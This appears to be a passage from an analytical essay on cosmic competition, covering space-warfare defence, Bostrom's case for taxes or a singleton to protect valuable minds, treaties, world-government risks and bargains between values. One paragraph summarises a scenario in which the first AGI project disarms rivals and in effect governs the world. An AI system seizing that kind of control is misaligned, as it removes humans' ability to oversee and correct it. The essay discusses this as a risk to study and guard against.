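In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the probability of a strong defensive advantage at about 80%, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can defend them with little effort. Everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so he thought a small share of a system's resources would protect it unless an attacker used far more. He gave no calculation, and he acknowledged that the most efficient large structures may be too slow to dodge attacks, in which case a safe civilisation would have to do without them.

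The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a fuller case in a 2025 post on Beren's Blog, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He imagined a war between two civilisations that each use the energy of every star in their galaxy, with weapons limited only by known physics. Rob Wiblin goes through the analysis in *War in space*, a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, using neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, a short distance that favours the attacker.

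Laser beams arrive without warning. If a galaxy's worth of lasers could fire at one point with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts, they would deliver enough energy in about a thousandth of a second to blow the Earth apart. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes just as long to get there. The beam can hit a star or a planet, whose position is predictable, but it will almost certainly miss a habitat that has been changing course at random for those five million years.

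Projectiles can steer towards a habitat as they approach, but they are slower than light. At 0.9 of the speed of light, a projectile would arrive more than 250,000 years after the defender saw it launch. The defender would only need to deflect it. A sideways push of one metre per second, a century before impact, would move it more than three million kilometres off course, about 250 times the width of the Earth. The projectile could steer back, but the attacker would have had to accelerate the fuel for this and send it the whole distance, while the defender's lasers would be close to their power supply.

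An invasion fleet would have to brake to stop at its target, and Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that a braking rocket fires its exhaust towards its target. The fleet would be visible to defenders for thousands of years. A magnetic sail would also give off radiation that they could see.

Millidge advises defenders to take their stars apart and scatter the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, so that an attack would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". This fits his earlier, gloomier post, *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), which calls planets a deathtrap because they are easy to see and can't move. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that a land grab lasting a few million years could decide who owns the universe.

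*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an unsigned critique of Millidge's physics, disputes some of the details. It objects to the suggestion that habitats could shelter behind a giant black hole, because the black hole's gravity would focus light on them. It also estimates that defenders would have about 4,000 seconds to act while a projectile moving at 0.9 of the speed of light crossed the last light-hour to its target. With sensors only at the target, they would have about 400 seconds, because the light revealing the projectile would take an hour to arrive. Defence would therefore need sensors spread over a wide region. *Colder War*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, is much more pessimistic and expects deterrence to fail in space, which would give each side a reason to strike first.

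Millidge's argument seems convincing for the case he chose, a mature civilisation that has prepared for attack. It barely covers newcomers. Sandberg and Armstrong estimated that probes would need about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use. To reach Andromeda 40 years before its rival, a fleet would have to be about 16 parts in a million faster. If the Eudaimonians really lost only a trillionth of their speed, they would arrive about 80 seconds after the Locusts. The better they copied the Locusts, the more often both would arrive before either had the resources to defend itself. Chance delays would separate many of the arrivals, but in some galaxies the two sides would have to fight or agree on a border.

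Wiblin also argues that conquest would leave an attacker worse off, since a paperclip maximiser, for example, would make more paperclips by staying at home. He makes an exception for attackers who want to destroy another civilisation for its own sake. A locust that only wanted to grow would not fall under this exception, but it might still attack its neighbours while they were young and weak.

### The physical facts that would decide it

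The number of generations in the race, and so how much selection can change the probes, would depend on how far a probe can jump without being destroyed and whether it can refuel without stopping. Physicists can estimate the average density of dust between the stars, but they are much less sure how much of it is in grains large enough to wreck a fast probe.

How far the race can run depends on dark energy, the unexplained influence that makes the universe's expansion accelerate. Shulman's and Sandberg's arguments both relied on expansion putting distant galaxies out of reach. If dark energy faded, probes could travel much further, and speed differences too small to matter over ten billion light-years might become decisive.

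Nobody knows whether an attacker could start a destructive chain reaction such as vacuum decay. Greenblatt put the chance that some agent could trigger it at about 40%. He left this out of his estimate for defence because vacuum decay would not gain anyone any resources.

How much of its resources a civilisation must spend on defence may also depend on how long it wants to keep them. Sandberg cites an argument that resources could be worth up to 10³⁰ times more in the far future, because computers need less energy as the universe cools. To benefit, a civilisation would have to guard its stores for trillions of years. If it could defend them for only a million years, it could use them at once and still support many happy lives. Its members could enjoy 99% of a galaxy's output if defence takes 1%, but if defence takes nearly everything, they will have little left to enjoy, much like locusts,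 even after winning the race.

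## Whether competition could be limited, and at what price

A civilisation that had to spend nearly all its resources on defence would have far more left to enjoy if somebody restrained its attackers. The argument for a valueless future assumes that nobody does. Bostrom thinks somebody could, because although evolution made us, no law of nature prevents us from changing which traits it favours from now on. People could prevent agents that care only about growth from arising, or change conditions so that such agents no longer grow fastest. He doesn't think prevention would be enough, because new variants keep appearing even when copying is perfect, and some people alive today would gladly become such agents. Prevention would require those people to disappear, and he sees no ethical way to bring that about.

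### Changing what counts as fit

How fast an agent multiplies depends on its surroundings, which in a society include laws, taxes and other people's attitudes. Bostrom rejects the complaint that changing these would mean helping "the weak and unfit", because whoever sets the rules already helps decide who is strong.

He would leave most unfeeling agents alone, because many would be harmless and some useful. Robots that owned property and felt nothing might produce so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more resources, even if their share of the total shrank. A ban on outsourcing would forbid the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that those minds still thrive and outsourcing continues where it is most useful.

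Suppose agents can double their holdings every generation, and music lovers spend 2% of the gain on music. Music lovers end each generation with 1.98 times what they had, while joyless agents end with 2 times. A government then taxes the joyless agents 1% of their gain and shares the money among the music lovers in proportion to their holdings. If the two groups own equal amounts, both end with 1.99 times what they had. If the joyless agents own 90% of everything, the subsidy per unit of holdings is nine times as large, and the music lovers catch up because they end with 2.07 times what they had. If the joyless agents own only 10%, the subsidy is tiny and the music lovers fall behind. The two groups therefore each settle at half of the total, much as the hawks and doves did.

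Music still uses resources in this example, but it no longer puts anyone at a disadvantage, so the premise that valuable things slow growth no longer holds. The policy works only if the government can tell who is enjoying the music. An unconscious agent that could imitate delight for less than the subsidy was worth would outgrow the real music lovers, just as deceptive programs spread in Harris's model. A tax on outsourcing avoids part of this problem because a sale leaves a record whether or not anyone feels anything, but a mind that felt nothing and did all its own work would pay no tax.

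### What a free market would miss

Governments don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy themselves more. People who value eudaemonic lives can presumably pay for them, but Bostrom gives three reasons why this might not be enough.

One is theft, since agents bent on growth might become powerful enough to rob the others through a coup, many small raids or laws they had lobbied for. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects the more productive side to come out ahead. Another is that owners' values may change over the ages, or their heirs may want something else.

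The third reason is free riding. Suppose a million people all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. Each £1,000 donation to a conservation fund improves the agents' prospects by an amount worth a penny to each person, or £10,000 in total. If everyone gives £1,000, each person gets a benefit worth £10,000. But someone who keeps the £1,000 loses only a penny's worth of that benefit, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, nobody gives and the eudaemonic agents die out.

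Free riding is probably the easiest of the three problems to solve. Each person would be £9,000 better off with either a compulsory payment or a contract that took effect only once everyone had signed. Preventing theft requires police who are stronger than the thieves, and no police force can stop owners from changing their minds.

### Rival powers and the singleton

A country that taxed its joyless agents would still compete with other countries. In the example, the country's wealth multiplies by 1.99 each generation once the two groups are equal, while the wealth of a neighbour full of untaxed joyless agents doubles. If the two countries start with equal wealth, the neighbour owns 99% of their combined wealth after about 917 generations, or two and a half years if a generation lasts a day. Bostrom concludes that local policies only move selection up a level, from individuals to the powers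 that govern them. A singleton has no rivals, so it could protect its music lovers without being outgrown.

His conclusion is less drastic than it sounds because he uses "singleton" broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a moral code so widely shared that people enforce it themselves. It could leave most lives undisturbed and allow experiments, since it could step in later if one went wrong. To govern distant colonies, it could give every coloniser a basic desire to obey its laws and require the same of their descendants, with stricter checks as technology improved. Colonists would then stay loyal through the same accurate inheritance that makes locusts dangerous. It could also postpone settling space until it knew how to do this.

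But a power can keep its policies if its rivals can't conquer it. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, who kept hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. If a galaxy is as hard to invade as those islands once were, its owners can tax whomever they like. They would lose the race for unclaimed galaxies but would keep their own, so Bostrom's argument is much stronger for rivals on one planet than for those millions of light-years apart.

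Bostrom suggests that some eudaemonic agents might also survive without anyone planning a singleton, by joining the winning side in a war over resources. The winning alliance would still have to stop the same selection from starting among its own members, so it would become a kind of singleton. He calls this a costly and risky detour. The outcome also depends on nobody using a weapon that kills everyone, and on eudaemonic agents joining before they become too rare, since at one in a million they would have little to offer a coalition.

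Separate powers might also agree on limits without a war. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who prevented overfishing in the 1970s by dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved to the next one each day, and watched one another without any outside authority. Governments also agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Future powers might back a treaty with large deposits that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

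Joint building carries the risk that a participant will hide malicious code in the system. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code for an imaginary nuclear inspection that was supposed to cheat while looking honest. The winning program could make a detector accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. A treaty can also limit competition only if nearly everyone wants the limit. Alanya's fishers all wanted there to be fish the next year, but a locust-like replicator that loves burning galaxies would not want restraint.

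### Cronus and his children

Carlsmith thinks that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least over locust-like values, and he finds this prospect frightening. He compares it to Cronus, who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A society that feared new kinds of agent might destroy them before they grew powerful, even if most of them would have been harmless. It might also limit reproduction, economic growth, technology, armies and the settlement of space.

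In the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, the interviewee answers people who trust competition because it produced us. He imagines small fish that give rise to medium fish, which could in turn give rise to big fish that eat the medium ones. A medium fish can be glad that the process got this far and still want it to stop. But he also thinks that our present morals are incoherent and that we have a great deal to learn, some of it unwelcome. Much of our learning has come from open competition between ideas and institutions. A ruler who ended all competition would also remove the pressure that exposes the ruler's own mistakes.

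Carlsmith isn't sure that such control is possible. Selection acts on ideas, habits and organisations as well as on agents, and people can go from wanting power as a means to wanting it for its own sake. The most pessimistic people think that stopping all of this would take what the interview calls "fractal totalitarianism", meaning control at every scale. He replies that nobody needs to stop all of it, because existing economies already allow most competition and forbid a few kinds, such as violence. This is reasonable if only a few kinds are dangerous, but the authority would have to identify them in advance and keep doing so as technology changed.

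Even a civilisation that perfectly controlled its own competition could not control aliens. When asked what would happen if a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness met one that hadn't, Carlsmith answered that the first would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race. He guesses that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach. A light policy would also weaken a civilisation less than a heavy one. In the tax example, the civilisation grows by half a per cent less per generation than it could have, which might not matter for two generations between galaxies but would matter a great deal for thousands.

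### Rot, and competent tyranny

Some critics think a single global order is the greater danger. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Robin Hanson lists the usual objections that one failure would affect everyone and that no outside force could oppose a tyranny or a suicidal policy. He adds that a world government might decay. Large computer programs grow so tangled that their owners eventually replace them, and legal codes become tangled in the same way. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires fall. When there are many such systems, new ones replace those that decay, but a world government would have no rival to replace it.

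These comparisons suggest a danger but give little sense of its size, and one of Hanson's own cases suggests it may be avoidable. The Earth's biosphere has no outside rival, yet it keeps producing new forms because its members compete with one another. A singleton that forbade a few things and left everything else to competition might do the same. Hanson asks whether keeping global systems simple and modular would be enough to avoid the danger, but leaves the question open.

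In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about the opposite problem, a world government that works too well. He has long promoted futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. If a world futarchy had the goal of lasting as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might suppress every rival and let humanity dwindle in comfort until it went extinct. He disagrees with Bostrom partly because he thinks competition could leave frontier settlers with lives that are hard but still good.

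The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, explains why a global tyranny might last longer than past ones. Its rulers would have no outside world to show them that a better way of life was possible, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi accepts the danger and suggests measuring an effort by how much it lowers the probability that competition ruins the future:

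tractability = P(ruin) − P(ruin, given the effort)

Suppose an effort lowers this probability from 10% to 8% but raises the probability of permanent tyranny from 1% to 4%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the effort does more harm than good. Assadi suspects that the reduction in the first probability may be small. If competition shapes history so strongly that it could determine the future, deliberate decisions have probably had little effect on history, and ours may not have much either. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* urges people to understand the dangers now, before the movement for a world government makes significant progress.

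### A world government that nobody planned

People may not get to choose whether to have a singleton. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all human work, might become a singleton. If its systems improved themselves fast enough, the project could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Whoever controlled those systems would then in effect govern the world. Nobody knows whether progress will be that fast or that concentrated.

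The note argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a project led by several democratic governments, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. Its case for leaving out the rest of the world relies partly on a survey of 24 countries. Across all of them, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The project would reassure outsiders that it would respect their sovereignty, because frightened governments might otherwise steal the AI or attack.

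One of its proposals deals directly with selection by giving each country a fixed share of the votes, roughly in proportion to its present population. If every citizen, including digital citizens, had one vote instead, and one of two equally populous countries doubled its population every day, that country would have 128 times as many votes as the other after a week. The government would then reflect whatever values had led that country to multiply so quickly. Fixed shares remove this reward for multiplying. The drawback, as Forethought acknowledges, is that the shares may eventually bear no relation to each country's population.

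### Property, and a ban on locusts

Secure property rights would restrain competition much less. Bostrom notes that strict enforcement could confine the damage to resources that eudaemonic agents had never owned. Those agents would control a shrinking share of the whole but need not die out. If the unclaimed galaxies were also divided up in advance, nobody would gain by racing to them. But locusts could still burn their own galaxies and buy more from willing sellers, so property rights protect what exists without contradicting any premise about how fast each type grows. Property rights also need an enforcer, and if the strongest power is a locust, nobody can make it respect a boundary.

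Permanent rights would also lock in the starting shares. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth just before advanced AI becomes permanent ownership of space. In this scenario, some people buy up other people's galaxies, and the rest form a permanent underclass, though a rich one by the standards of 2026. Someone who cares only whether consciousness and music survive might accept this inequality, but someone who cares about fairness might not.

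A member of Carlsmith's audience proposed tolerating every kind of value except the locusts'. The proposal targets the premise that some agents spend nothing on valuable things. Carlsmith replied that it would help if only a narrow range of values proved dangerous, but that people would first have to consider all the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage. The proposal would be easier to carry out now, because no full locusts exist yet to vote against it or fight it.

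The law would also have to define a locust, even though many agents might be only partly locusts. Suppose it required everyone to spend at least 5% of their gains on things worth having. Agents that spent 5% would outgrow those that spent 10%, until nearly everyone spent only the minimum, on whatever satisfied the law most easily. Even so, 5% of a galaxy's output could provide a great deal worth having, such as music, if the law defined those things well.

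In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith says he has grown uneasy about treating locusts as an enemy that must never exist, because agents differ in how much they want power for its own sake. He would like bargains to include everyone where possible.

### Bargains between values

Agents with different values can often both gain from a deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines a large group that wants something like an ordinary good life and a small group that wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it hoped for. A group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom might even share resources, by creating beings who have both.

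The gains from a deal shrink when both sides want as much as possible of everything and can't combine their aims. A locust is an extreme case, since it always wants the next galaxy and has to destroy it to enjoy it. Deals also invite threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover meets their demands. MacAskill warns in his essay that even a few such threats, if anyone carried them out, could destroy much of the future's value. A strong central authority might prevent threats, but it could also prevent worthwhile deals. If a few people hold all the power, nobody will bargain for most values. If a majority rules, it might ban something that it finds pointless but a minority treasures.

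Some deals may be possible only before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that the United States and China might agree to share future resources before either knows which will dominate. If each expects an even chance of getting everything or nothing, both may prefer a guaranteed half. Once one has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Because people may misunderstand what they are giving up, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends a limit on how much of the future anyone can stake, and a way to cancel deals that were clearly mistaken when people made them.

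Carlsmith points out that if every party is rational and can make promises that last forever, a good bargain follows almost by definition. He doubts that anyone will be able to make such promises in time. A treaty signed before technology stops advancing has to survive inventions that its signatories did not foresee. If it fails, competition resumes among whatever agents exist by then.

### What democracies already do

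Another questioner remarked that Carlsmith's conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do when they set targeted limits on markets. Carlsmith largely agreed, and said the true answer is sometimes boring. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends this view at length, arguing that markets can keep allocating goods and encouraging invention in the far future, while democratic institutions pay for public goods, redistribute wealth peacefully and correct mistakes. It cautions that grander schemes, such as the "long reflection", in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible, sound liberal in the abstract but might not be liberal in practice.

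Existing institutions contain most of Bostrom's remedy. Taxes overcome free riding, courts and police deter theft, and redistribution changes who can afford to multiply. Countries can also keep rules for a long time that put them at a disadvantage against rivals. Assadi mentions that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them less competitive. But these institutions developed among people who take decades to raise a child. A democracy whose citizens could copy themselves overnight would have to limit copying or change how it counts votes, and either would be a substantial change.

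There is also a case for making as few permanent decisions as possible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about who governs space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. *AGI and World Government* describes a project whose members would renegotiate its rules after a fixed number of years, as the members of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, once did. A regime that actually gives up its powers on schedule can't become a permanent tyranny. But a locust-like replicator with a 1% advantage needs thousands of generations to take over, so someone would have to renew the limits on competition every time they expired.
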